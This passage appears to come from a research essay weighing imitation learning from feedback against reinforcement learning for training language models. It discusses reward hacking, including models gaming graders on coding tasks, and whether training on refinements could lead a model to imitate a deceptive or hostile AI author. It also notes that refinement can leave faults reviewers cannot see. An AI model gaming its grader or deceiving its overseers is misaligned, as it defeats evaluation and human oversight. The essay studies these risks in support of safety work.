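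These two studies are weak evidence against refinements, because their SFT used text from outside the trained model, and Lin and Han got better results with edits of the model's own answers. Adhinarta and colleagues' results for SDPO are more relevant, since its training text comes from the model itself. Training with SDPO on any of four science subjects lowered accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points on average, while GRPO raised it by about 1 point.

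An experiment could settle this question by using the same flawed evaluator to train one model on refinements and another with reinforcement learning, then counting each model's exploits once both reach the same true performance, but none of these studies does this.

### Distance and inspection

The evidence is mixed for one possible defense of ILF, that it keeps a model close to its starting point. GPT-3 moved further from its starting point when trained on refinements than when trained on human-written summaries.

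Reinforcement learning can also limit how far a model moves from its starting point. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* adds a KL penalty for moving away from the character that the starting model adopts by default. Models gamed the grader in up to 49.8% of coding tasks without the penalty, but adding it kept hacking low while accuracy still improved. The penalty applies to text that the model writes during training, so it can discourage an exploit as soon as the model discovers it. SFT has no such penalty and does not directly correct behaviour that never appears in the refinements.

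A stronger reply is that people can inspect the targets before training on them. Chen and colleagues' final training set had 78 programs, which one person could read in a day. Each of Chaudhry's GRPO runs generated 19,200 answers in 300 batches and updated the model after each batch, so nobody could have read all the answers before training began.

Screening a fixed training set can help a great deal. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, a loophole in the training environment cut true accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.4% to 5.7%, and SFT on filtered answers recovered much of the lost accuracy. The advantage shrinks as datasets grow, and inspection can miss traits transmitted through text that looks harmless.

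### Predicting what a bad AI would write

Even if SFT produces a predictor, the predictor may not be safe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a system that infers what kind of world and author would have produced the text so far. On this view, fine-tuning works like additional evidence, which fits the Bayesian reading of ILF.

That evidence is about how things look. In the paper's example, a camera points at a diamond in a vault. A system that predicts the camera's picture gives the same output whether the diamond is safe or a thief has put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, selecting refinements by an evaluator's approval teaches the model what approved answers look like, even though some of them are bad.

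The more distinctive concern is that a model trained to produce excellent text may learn to predict AI authors, and some of the AI authors it might predict could be deceptive or hostile. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess must have been played by humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. The same may happen with writing. Suppose AIs write 1% of all texts on a subject, and one in 20 of their texts is excellent, compared with one in 10,000 of those by people. An excellent text then has an 83% chance of being by an AI.

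There was an early sign of the first part of this when text-davinci-002 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". The paper notes that the model's instruction tuning may have encouraged this answer.

ILF is particularly exposed to the risk that the model learns to predict an AI author, because a model usually writes the refinements. Its developers acknowledged this and suggested telling the reviser to write as much like a human as possible, then selecting the refinements that look most human. This seems like a weak fix. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that recognising generated text is probably easier than producing text that can't be recognised, so a capable model might still identify the author as an AI. It might even learn to predict an AI that pretends to be human. Corrections written by people would be better, but expensive.

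The extreme version of the concern, in which a model imitates a hostile superintelligence, remains speculative. A milder version has some support from emergent misalignment, where a model seems to generalize from a narrow set of bad answers to a bad character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests that such training may activate a representation the model already has. Since chatbots already present themselves as AIs, whether the refinements look like the work of a trustworthy AI may matter more than whether they look human.

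The concern doesn't clearly favour reinforcement learning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats RLHF with a KL penalty as another way to condition a predictor, though the resulting model is less certain to remain a predictor.

### Faults that people don't see

Somebody who couldn't write a good legal brief may still notice that one contradicts itself. This gives critiques an advantage over demonstrations, which require a person who can do the task, but not over RLHF, because people who compare two answers don't have to write one either.

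People can't comment on faults they don't notice, and refinement may make those faults harder to find. Suppose a set of drafts contains 60 faults that a reviewer could notice and 40 that the reviewer could not. If refinement based on the reviewer's comments fixes 54 of the noticeable faults, 46 faults remain, and the reviewer can't notice 40 of them (87%). The text has improved, but it looks more reliable than it is because the reviewer could notice only 6 of the remaining faults.

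The ILF team proposed that AI assistants could help people write feedback, and that a selector could learn to predict how people with this help would judge each refinement. The assistant must then find any fault in the output and convince the person that it exists.

The second part can be hard, at least when the judge is a model. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic commented on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers knew which solutions were correct and rewarded the critic for convincing a judge model of the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of convincing the judge. The debate method also uses reinforcement learning, so assisted critique isn't a reason to prefer imitation.
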